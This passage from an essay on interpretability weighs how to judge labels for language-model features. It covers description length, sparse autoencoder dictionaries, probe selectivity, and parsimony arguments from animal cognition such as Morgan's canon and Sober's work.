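To correct label A, we have to tell her which 100 of its 200 texts are active. Singling out one of the possible selections takes the base-2 logarithm of their number. For label B, we have to single out 95 of its 110 texts, and also 5 of the 890 that it does not cover:

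$$\text{A: } 20 + \log_2\binom{200}{100} = 20 + 195.9 \approx 216$$

$$\text{B: } 35 + \log_2\binom{110}{95} + \log_2\binom{890}{5} = 35 + 60.0 + 42.1 \approx 137$$

We can ignore the bits needed to state the counts, since there are about 17 for either label. Label B takes 15 more bits to state but needs about 94 fewer bits of corrections, so its total description is about 79 bits shorter.

Now suppose we have only 100 texts, of which 10 are active. Label A covers 20 texts, including all 10, and label B covers 11, including 9. The totals are 20 + 17.5 = 37.5 bits for A and 35 + 5.8 + 6.5 = 47.3 bits for B, so the shorter label has the lower total. The labels are about as accurate as before, but B now prevents too few mistakes to make up for its extra length. With 200 texts in the original proportions, B again has the lower total, at 53 bits to A's 57. How much detail a label should have therefore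 depends on how much data we have.

We can state the same comparison in Bayesian terms, because a message of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$. Before we look at any texts, label A is $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times as probable as label B. The 1,000 texts favour B by a factor of about $2^{94}$, which makes B $2^{79}$ times as probable as A. With only 100 texts, A is still about 870 times as probable as B. These odds assume that the texts are independent, and a thousand passages from a few websites would provide much less evidence. If we measure complexity in bits, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula is the two-part description length with its sign reversed.

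The 20 and 35 bits also depend on the language we use to state the labels. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. Only about a million labels can therefore have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, and if we shorten some descriptions, we have to lengthen others. In a language with a single word for what label B describes, B might be the shorter label. This would not matter with 1,000 texts, where B leads by 79 bits, but it could easily reverse A's lead of 10 bits with 100 texts. English has short names for things that English speakers often talk about, but whether labels that use those names are more likely to be true is a separate question.

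### Dennett's test for a real pattern

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses description length to decide whether a pattern exists. Its example is a set of pictures of 900 black and white dots, made by printing five black bars and then adding random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, we can send a much shorter description, such as "ten black followed by ten white" and so on, with a list of exceptions. If there is a lot of noise, the list gets so long that nothing is saved. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever finds that description.

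Giving a picture a name doesn't shorten its description, because every possible picture of 900 dots would need its own name, and most of those names would have to be as long as the pictures. Similarly, a researcher who invents a word for "whatever activates this feature" has not found a pattern.

Both labels in the invented example pass the test easily, because listing all 1,000 texts as active or inactive takes 1,000 bits. But the test is too easy for features that are rarely active. A message that uses no label and only identifies which 100 of the 1,000 texts are active takes 464 bits, and a label should at least make the message shorter than that. In the small sample, the message without a label takes 44 bits, so label A is a small improvement at 37.5 bits, while label B, at 47.3, is worse than no label.

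Dennett does not think we always have to choose between patterns. He imagines two people betting on what comes next in a series. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes few. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, and there may be no fact about which person is right. Which pattern to use depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical. Description length seems to settle the choice only because it requires us to list every exception. Someone who just wants to find texts worth reading can use label A and remember that it is wrong half the time, without listing the exceptions.

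He was mainly interested in beliefs, which he thought were real in the same way. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If we recognised the chess program, we could instead ask what a good move would be. This would take far less computation, because we would be treating groups of cells as standing for pieces and moves.

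Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's idea to language models. They think linguists have already identified many of the most important real patterns of language, and that anyone who wants to understand how a model handles language must use linguists' concepts, such as "plural subject", or reinvent them. They contrast this with a pessimistic view they find in AI research, that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. This could be true of a whole model even if many of its features have short, accurate labels.

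### Dictionaries as codes

Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how hard it is to say which of two dictionaries is simpler. One dictionary has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and needs two active features to describe a coloured shape. The other has nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one active feature. SAE training penalises active features but not dictionary size, so it favours the dictionary of nine.

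Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to compare dictionaries by description length instead. One person sends an activation to another as a list of active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild it. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message for one token takes at most about

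$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

because $\log_2 D$ bits are enough to name one feature. For the coloured shapes, if we ignore strengths, picking one of nine combinations takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Picking one of three colours and one of three shapes takes $2\log_2 3$ bits, which is the same. The messages are equally long, but the dictionary of six is shorter to send.

For GPT-2, a typical SAE with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one is active at a time. By the formula, this takes 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, which is the product of the two terms rather than their sum.) The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because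 its reconstruction accounted for only 93 percent of the variance.

These figures exclude the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit only once. At 8 bits per number, the SAE's 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits. Using the SAE instead of sending raw activations saves that many bits after roughly 39,000 tokens. If a dictionary had an entry for every possible text, the savings would never make up for its size, however much text was sent.

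Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs that rebuilt the images equally well. The sparsest SAE had features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these two, with features for strokes that several digits share. Because a very compact code can be unreadable, the researchers also require that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results.

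Description length can also show when a dictionary should have a separate feature for a combination. Suppose properties X and Y each occur in 10 percent of texts. A dictionary could have two features, for X and for Y, or three, for "X only", "Y only" and "both". The version with three always has fewer active features on average. These are the bits per text if we code each feature separately:

| How often X and Y occur together | Two features | Three features |
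|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of texts, as expected by chance | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8 percent of texts | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If two properties occur independently, the shorter description gives each its own feature. If they usually occur together, the shorter description gives the combination its own feature, even though the model may represent the properties separately. Which description is shorter therefore depends on the texts we happen to use.

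### Atomic features

Different SAEs trained on one model often yield different features, which suggests that a dictionary says more about the method than about the model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one correct dictionary after all. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions out of a fixed set of $M$, which they call atoms. Under this assumption, they proved two things about any rival dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly:

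- It cannot manage with fewer than $K$ active features on every input.
- If it has fewer than $M$ features, it needs at least $2K$ of them on some input.

For example, suppose there are 100,000 atoms and never more than 50 are active at once. A dictionary with 99,999 features would need at least 100 active features on some input, so a slight reduction in size would greatly reduce sparsity.

The proof requires the model to combine atoms in every possible way, with strengths that vary freely. Smith's coloured shapes do not meet this condition, because no shape is both red and blue. The dictionary of nine can therefore be exact with a single active feature. Natural language also leaves out many combinations, so the theorem answers Smith's worry only where the model's inputs are varied enough.

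Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Under a second theorem, which covers this case, a small SAE should recover the most common atoms and a larger one should recover those and more, provided that the number of active features is right and no two atoms always occur together. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree on its own they would need another word to cancel the sidewalk, so the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

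They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for a standard method that does not look for sparse features. This is good evidence that many features don't depend on the details of training, though a large minority do. Nobody has yet repeated the test on the activations inside a text-generating model.

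The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's dictionary include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that such features are "molecules", each a mixture of a particular atom and a shared one for the region, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong to separate them. If so, the direction that researchers labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is partly a direction for San Francisco. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, features for words beginning with different pairs of letters overlapped much less in the largest dictionary (median cosine similarity 0.008) than in one a quarter of its size (0.144). No one has checked whether the bridge feature would also overlap less with its neighbours in a larger dictionary.

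### When a dictionary is too sparse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active features for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and that an SAE with too few learns directions that correspond to nothing in the model. Researchers have usually treated this number as a matter of preference, with fewer being better as long as the reconstruction stays accurate.

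In one experiment, researchers built artificial activations from five known directions, with two active on average. The first direction tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE that could use two features per input on average found all five directions. The researchers then started an SAE at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 features per input on average. Training moved it away from the solution and mixed some of the first direction into its features for the other four. When the first direction instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, the SAE subtracted some of it from those features. Similarly, if French poetry and Harry Potter rarely occur together in a language model's training text, an SAE's feature for French poetry might include a negative component along the Harry Potter direction.

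The false features do better on the objective that SAEs are trained on. In a larger test with 50 known directions, 11 were active on average, but the SAE was allowed only 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct directions, also limited to 5, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, some move away from the correct directions always reduces the error. Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, but in their tests many features stayed correct, whereas allowing too few made every feature incorrect.

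*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) traces the problem to concepts that occur together. Suppose 80 of 100 recipes mention salt and pepper, 10 mention only salt and 10 mention only pepper. We can have two features, but only one can be active per recipe, at a fixed strength. With separate features for salt and pepper, we leave out one ingredient in 80 recipes. With a "salt and pepper" feature and a "salt" feature, we leave out one in only 10. Anyone who labelled the combined feature from its strongest examples would describe the dictionary correctly but mistake two ingredients for one.

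Mencattini and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if every feature in a dictionary stands for one thing, the average error plus the average number of active features equals the average number of concepts present. The recipes contain 1.8 concepts on average, so such a dictionary can avoid all error only by using an average of 1.8 active features per recipe. They also found that none of the common measures of interpretability clearly detects features that mix concepts, and that scores based on automatic labels did worse than much simpler measures.

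The right number of active features per token is harder to find for a real model, where nobody knows the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap between a dictionary's directions, which should be low when there is little mixing. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once fewer than about 200 features were active per token, and the features were also most useful for probing near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per token. The measure is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one, since the overlap sometimes stays low over a wide range.

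Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Ayonrinde's description-length method can't set the number of active features for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares only dictionaries that rebuild activations about equally well. The atomic theory assumes that researchers have already chosen the right sparsity. In both cases, that sparsity is a fact about the model that researchers have to discover.

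### How complex a probe may be

A complex probe can compute something that the model does not. In Othello-GPT, for example, a nonlinear probe can turn "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" by determining whose turn it is, so its success does not show that the model represents colours.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of the work a probe does. They gave each word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and compared the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the definition as

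$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

A probe that predicts parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy and random labels with 92 percent accuracy has a selectivity of only 3 points, the difference between the two. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode them in any organised way.

Researchers still use such controls in 2026, but they now design them around the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict the colour of an object. In one Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82 percent of the time, but the control reached 88 percent. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which ones were common. The same happened in all six models, although in most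 of them the researchers could still steer the model to name the right colours.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model answers directly, and trained probes to predict which states help. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

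Another common check is to give the real and control probes the same capacity and then try a more complex probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did both with small models trained on tasks such as judging whether a count is odd or even. On that task, the real probes were almost perfect, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance. Replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear one raised a typical score only from 0.961 to 0.969, and sometimes lowered the score, so the results did not depend on the probe being linear.

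Selectivity can also understate what a model has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that selectivity was negative throughout training for both the distance between grammatically linked words and a word's depth in the sentence structure. These properties depend more on the context than on the word, so a probe could learn random labels attached to words more easily than the properties themselves. Selectivity for both still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the model was learning something about them.

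Instead of training a probe, many researchers now subtract the average activation on one group of texts from that on another and use the difference as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that control tasks do not carry over unchanged to this method, because the direction comes from a separate set of texts and its capacity is fixed. The paper uses random labels and random directions as two separate controls, and compares the real result with the spread of each control's results.

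Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured a probe's complexity in bits. In the version with a sender and a receiver that *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes, both have the activations $x_i$, but only the sender has the labels $y_i$. A probe that gives the correct labels probabilities $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ lets the sender transmit them in

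$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) \text{ bits.}$$

The receiver also needs the probe. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), there are two standard ways to account for this. One adds a penalty for the complexity of the probe's weights. The other sends the labels in sequence, and both sides retrain the probe on the labels sent so far, so the sender never has to transmit the probe.

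To illustrate the second way, suppose we want to send 1,000 singular or plural labels, which take 1 bit each without a probe. At one layer, a probe works after 100 examples and then needs only 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.3 = 370 bits. At another layer, the probe ends up just as accurate but needs 500 examples first, for a total of 500 + 500 × 0.3 = 650 bits. The first layer encodes grammatical number in a form that is easier to learn, which we would miss if we compared only accuracy. This may make it a better place to look for the feature that later layers use, but we can only tell whether they use it by making an edit.

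### Which description should be short

A short description of one part of a network may not be a short description of what the network does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that SAEs provide short descriptions of a model's activations. The paper's own method does the same for the weights that matter on a given input. But researchers want to understand the computation itself, and a short list of weights is only a rough guide to how simple that computation is.

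The earlier network that computes $(x+y)\times z$ shows the difference. It performs eight operations: two to compute each of its two hidden units, two to square them, a subtraction and a division. The algorithm has only two, an addition and a multiplication. But to find the algorithm's variables in the network, we also need a map, here the change of coordinates, which adds four operations: an addition, a subtraction and two divisions. With the map included, the algorithm is still shorter than the network's own steps, but by two operations instead of six. If we never count the map, we can make any algorithm look simple by moving the difficult steps into the map, which is how an unrestricted map can match a network to an algorithm the network does not carry out.

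## Whether parsimony can rule out a meaning

Two labels for a feature may both pass every available test even though one posits less than the other. One could reject the richer label for that reason alone. We would then say that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents patterns in the input, such as which tokens tend to occur together, rather than the bridge. We would also not describe other features in terms of beliefs or feelings.

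### The argument from parsimony

A careful version of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lean content, such as a pattern of tokens, accounts for everything researchers have observed about the feature, including when it is active and what it does.
2. A rich content, such as the bridge, a belief or a feeling, accounts for the same observations no better.
3. The rich content commits us to more. Anyone who accepts it must still accept that the feature responds to patterns in the input, because the model receives nothing else. They must then add a connection to a steel structure, or a state of believing or feeling.
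4. When two hypotheses account for the evidence equally well, we should reject the one that commits us to more.
5. We should therefore reject the rich content.

People usually apply this reasoning to whole models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin with the view that language models understand nothing, which they call deflationary and describe as the most parsimonious. On this view, a model only tracks which words follow which. It continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" depending on how often each followed those words in its training text. Such a model would resemble Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses and rejects a similar challenge, that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully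 explain what models do.

Beckmann and Queloz do not dispute that simpler explanations are better, but they answer that word counting cannot explain what researchers have found inside models. Besides the bridge feature and Othello-GPT, they discuss a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

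Researchers call such a sudden improvement grokking, and it usually makes a network simpler by description length or similar measures. A table of all the sums would have 12,769 entries, while the rule fits on one line, so in this case the deflationary view is neither correct nor the simplest.

This is a good answer to the claim that networks can only memorise, but the network was small, and its training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions. The answer also does not address a subtler lean hypothesis. Someone can accept that the bridge feature responds to both photographs and Greek sentences and still say that it represents only a pattern in the input.

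Beckmann and Queloz present evidence that larger models often use several mechanisms for one task, some simple and some sophisticated, which raises a different difficulty for the argument. Claude 3.5, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last digits. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, a model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. It had evidently contained both memorised answers and more general procedures.

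When a model contains several competing mechanisms, finding a simple one is weak evidence that a richer one is absent. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms can overwhelm it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. The simplest explanation of the answers alone might be that the model judges plausibility and ignores logical form, but that would be wrong.

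### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have argued about this kind of inference since the nineteenth century, mostly as applied to animals. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, had a dog that learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had succeeded by accident and then repeated what worked, though many of his contemporaries would have credited it with understanding the latch. In 1894 he proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that we should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if we can attribute it to a lower one.

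Steward (2018) explains in *Morgan's Canon* that Morgan's scale had three levels: instinct, intelligence and reason. Morgan made an exception for animals that we already know from independent evidence to have the higher faculty. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most psychologists now read the canon as a principle of parsimony, but Morgan warned that the simplest explanation need not be true. He thought it was often simplest to assume that animals think as we do.

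The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four versions of the rule. He does not discuss language models, so the last column is an extension of his account:

| Version | What a researcher should do | For the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never explain animal behaviour by mental states | Describe only its causes and effects |
| Conservative | Accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data | Conclude that it represents patterns in the input |
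| Restraining | Accept a more sophisticated explanation only after eliminating the less sophisticated ones | Do not yet conclude that it represents the bridge |
| Cautionary | Remember how often researchers have over-interpreted animals | Remember how easily people over-interpret models |

The argument from parsimony needs the conservative version, and Fitzpatrick finds no good justification for that version. He calls one common use of it "armchair denialism". For example, some experiments suggest that animals can monitor their own mental states. Peter Carruthers showed that simpler processes could also explain the results, and concluded, at least provisionally, that animals lack this ability. Fitzpatrick objects that if the data fit both explanations, they give us no reason to accept either. The risk of crediting animals with too much is a reason to stay neutral, but always favouring the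 lower explanation makes us more likely to credit them with too little.

Steward describes a case in which researchers seem to have made this mistake. Infant rats make ultrasonic calls when taken from the nest, and some scientists interpreted these as cries of distress. Mark Blumberg and colleagues suggested that the calls are a by-product of a muscular contraction that helps blood return to the heart. They gave the rats a drug that slows the heart, and both the blood flow and the calls increased. Steward accepts that this result makes the by-product explanation more plausible, but argues that it does not show that the distress explanation is wrong.

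Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls evidentialism, under which we should not endorse an explanation if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to a rival, whether the rival is higher or lower. Steward agrees, and considers the worry that this rule would leave us unable to dismiss absurd hypotheses, such as that worker ants carry larvae to safety out of love for the colony. She answers that the relevant evidence goes far beyond the behaviour we are trying to explain. We would expect a creature capable of love to show distress at a death, for example, or to comfort others. Similarly, someone who proposes a rich label for a feature should look for the other effects we would expect if the label were correct.

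### What "lower" and "higher" could mean for a language model

Morgan thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reconstruct his reasoning from two assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough for some behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to think the higher one evolved. They call this a good argument, although defending the canon is not their main aim.

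Training can violate the first assumption. After the addition network had learned its rule, the penalty on large weights gradually removed the answers the network had memorised. If we ranked memorisation below calculation, Morgan's canon would lead us to attribute the finished network's answers to a memory it had largely lost. Steward mentions that in evolution, too, a lower faculty may waste away as a higher one develops.

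We could instead call a process "lower" if it is more common. Associative learning, in which an animal learns to link a stimulus or an action with what follows, occurs in nearly all vertebrates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that when a species is known to have this ability, it makes sense to rule it out before proposing something more sophisticated. Similarly, Ma, Liang and colleagues found that cue words alone activate many apparent "reasoning" features in language models, so it makes sense to test for a cue word first. We have no comparable evidence about how often features represent things rather than text about things.

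Steward suggests another sense of "lower", in which one explanation is lower than another if it commits us to fewer further abilities. On this account, "believes that the bridge is in San Francisco" is higher than "responds to the bridge", because a belief should also affect answers about how to get there. But those extra commitments also make the higher label easier to test. "The bridge" and "input about the bridge" seem to commit us to the same abilities, so neither ranks lower on this account.

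Training on human text can also reverse which is the stronger claim, that a system has a concept of fear or that it is afraid. An animal can presumably be afraid without having a concept of fear, so for animals the stronger claim is that they have the concept. A language model learns from many descriptions of frightened people, and representing fear helps it predict what they do next. It is less clear why prediction would require a state that plays the role of fear in the model itself. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) ranks mental states by how metaphysically demanding they are, and is more favorable to attributing the less demanding ones, such as beliefs and desires, to language models. By that ranking, saying that a model represents fear would be a much weaker claim than saying that it feels fear.

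For the same reason, we cannot simply transfer arguments about animals closely related to us to language models. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that if chimpanzees and humans behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that both inherited the same mental process than that two different ones evolved. Sober accepts only a weaker conclusion, that a trait's presence in humans makes it more probable in chimpanzees. Language models have no common ancestor with us, and they are trained to produce text that resembles ours, so we would expect them to write like people whether or not they share our mental processes.

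### When simplicity is evidence

Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, argues that appeals to simplicity need a reason, though he does not reject them. He looks at three ways simplicity might bear on what we should believe.

**Likelihood.** Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable on the first than on the second. Suppose we test the bridge feature on three new kinds of input. If a single content explains its activity, we might give each input a 0.9 chance of activating it. If it has learned separate responses to separate phrases, we might give each a 0.2 chance. When all three activate it, the ratio of the likelihoods is

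$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.2^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.008} \approx 91$$

in favour of the single content. The richer hypothesis is the simpler one here, because it posits one cause instead of several. Sober points out that the result depends on assumptions like these, and that under different ones separate causes have the higher likelihood.

Researchers have appealed to both kinds of simplicity in the debate over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see or know. Tomasello and Call argued that chimpanzees do, because this explains many different observations at once. Povinelli and Vonk argued that it is more parsimonious to suppose that chimpanzees respond to observable behaviour.

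**Predictive accuracy.** A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit old data closely and still predict new data badly. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this. In one form, it scores a model by

$$\ln L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one model of the bridge feature gives each of 12 phrases its own average strength, and $\ln L$ is −100. Another uses only two strengths, one for input about the bridge and one for everything else, and $\ln L$ is −104. The scores are −112 and −106, so we should expect the second to predict new data better, although it fits the old data less well.

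This does not help us choose between "the bridge" and "input about the bridge". Both labels give the same model with two strengths, so both score −106. Sober (2009), in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, discusses a principle of conservatism, under which we should prefer a model that posits only lower-level mental states if it fits the data equally well. He argues that the principle needs refinement. It is a preference for one kind of parameter, whereas AIC only counts parameters.

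Sober is sceptical that simpler theories have a higher prior probability, except in one clear case. A claim A can never be less probable than A and B together. If we have evidence for A and none for B, we can leave B open, which he calls using the "razor of silence". Using the "razor of denial", which means concluding that B is false, has no such justification.

For example, suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a feature responds to input about the bridge and, if it does, an even chance that it also represents the bridge. Adding the claim that it represents the bridge lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45, and so does adding the claim that it does not. The argument from parsimony concludes that we should reject the rich content, but its premises only justify leaving the question open.

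Its third premise also treats two different claims as one. The rich hypothesis includes the claim that the feature responds to patterns in the input, but the claim that the feature represents those patterns is a rival that needs its own evidence. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) cites a similar point from the chimpanzee debate, that an animal able to attribute beliefs would still have to do so by observing behaviour. Evidence that an animal uses behavioural cues therefore does not show that it lacks the ability. Similarly, a model that represented the bridge would still have to learn about it from its input.

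### Two contents for one vehicle

In animal psychology, appeals to parsimony often concern whether an additional internal state exists. Sober considers an animal that responds to a stimulus in two ways. The stimulus may cause an internal state that produces both responses, or it may cause each response separately. Suppose the animal encounters the stimulus 100 times and gives each response 50 times. The responses will coincide 50 times if an internal state that occurs half the time always produces both, and about 25 times if they are independent. We can therefore test whether the state exists rather than assume that it does not.

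Interpreters who disagree about what the bridge feature means can agree that the direction exists, what activates it and what it does. Changing its label from "input about the bridge" to "the bridge" does not add a cause to the model, so a preference for fewer causes does not favor either label. Steward makes a related point about Morgan's canon, that parsimony means positing fewer things, and that replacing a "higher" process with a "lower" one does not reduce the number of things posited.

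A defender of parsimony could reply that the richer label adds a relation between the feature and a steel structure in San Francisco. Whether that relation is a real addition depends on one's theory of content. On a structural theory, for example, the relation is that the model uses a match between its internal structure and the world. Someone who prefers the leaner label can accept that the model does this and still dispute whether it amounts to representation.

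The reply is much stronger when the richer label attributes an attitude. "Wants to mention the bridge" implies more than "represents the bridge", because we would expect a desire to guide different actions in different circumstances. Such a label posits more causes, but it also makes predictions that we can test without appealing to simplicity. A claim that the model feels something may go beyond what we can currently test. Sober's reasoning again supports withholding judgment about the untestable part rather than denying it.

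### Simple in which language?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and we examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and we don't. Every emerald we have examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the ones we have not examined by that date are blue.

"Green" seems simpler to us than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But "green" would seem more complicated to someone whose language had the basic words "grue" and "bleen" (the same as "grue" with blue and green exchanged), because they would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that any account of how we should draw conclusions from evidence depends on language in this way, because the evidence alone does not contain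 enough information to favour some conclusions over others.

Claims that one content is leaner than another have the same problem. In English, "the Golden Gate Bridge" takes four words, while the supposedly leaner alternative would have to specify which combinations of tokens, in every language the model can process, and which photographs count. If our vocabulary contained only tokens and their frequencies, describing the bridge would take longer.

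A possible reply is to use whichever vocabulary matches the model's encoding. In Othello-GPT, "black" and "mine" are related much as "green" and "grue" are. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. We can define either pair of words in terms of the other, so neither is simpler in itself. But linear probes read "mine" and "yours" from the model's activations much more accurately than "black" and "white". This gives us a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours", regardless of which words we happen to have.

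The reply works when rival descriptions correspond to different directions or different ways of reading them. We can't use it to decide whether a direction stands for the bridge or for input about the bridge, because both descriptions refer to the same direction. We would need some other reason to prefer one vocabulary before we could call either description simpler.

### Whether explanatory power leaves parsimony anything to do

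The explanatory-power criterion seems to make the argument from parsimony redundant. If a rich content explains something that the lean one does not, the argument's second premise is false. If it explains nothing more, the criterion already stops us from positing it, so we do not need a separate rule about simplicity. Where two contents explain the same things, the criterion supports only what they have in common, and parsimony could at most break the tie.

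However, the criterion tests contents one at a time, so an interpreter could use it to justify a long list of them. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages, of which 90 are about the Golden Gate Bridge, 6 are about other bridges and 4 are song lyrics. One interpreter labels it "the Golden Gate Bridge" and treats the other 10 passages as errors. Another gives it three contents, one for each group. Each may explain a pattern that the other two do not, and each may meet the criterion. If we always allowed this, a feature could have a separate content for every group of texts someone could find, and none of its activity would be a mistake.

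Some preference for fewer contents is therefore necessary, and we can justify it by predictive accuracy. Four song lyrics could easily activate the feature by coincidence, so the third content is justified only if new lyrics of the same kind also activate the feature. Otherwise, it only describes accidents in the first sample. Even a content that predicts new activity may describe a regular error, like mistaking foxes for dogs, unless suppressing that activity makes the model do worse.

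Parsimony is useful for limiting how many meanings we attribute to a feature, but it doesn't favour minimal ones. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a single meaning, while a list of the phrases that refer to the bridge may contain hundreds.

### Evidence, tie-breakers and defaults

Much of the disagreement about parsimony comes from treating it as a single principle when people use it for different purposes. Some people use it as evidence, claiming that a simpler interpretation is more likely to be true or to predict new data. We can ask what assumptions support that claim, as Sober does. Others use it to break ties when they need a phrase for a database and the evidence doesn't settle which one to use. Choosing the shorter phrase for this reason should not make anyone more confident that it is right. Still others treat the simpler interpretation as a default that stands until someone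 proves it wrong.

Scientists often adopt default hypotheses, but these are easy to mistake for findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* discusses researchers who call associative learning the "null hypothesis". In a statistical test, the null hypothesis has a special status because researchers have to rule out chance variation before claiming an effect. A psychological hypothesis doesn't gain that status just by being less sophisticated. "The feature represents only patterns in the input" is also a substantive claim, and anyone who asserts it needs evidence.

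People tend to see minds where there are none. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, almost everyone who watched a film of moving shapes described them in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. Steward argues that the best way to correct for this bias is to investigate the alternatives, since defaulting to lean explanations adds an opposite bias that can make us miss what is there. Karl von Frisch took seriously the idea that honeybees communicate by dancing, which led him to discover that they use the dance to tell each other the direction, distance and quality of food. For years afterwards, critics maintained that bees found the food by smell.

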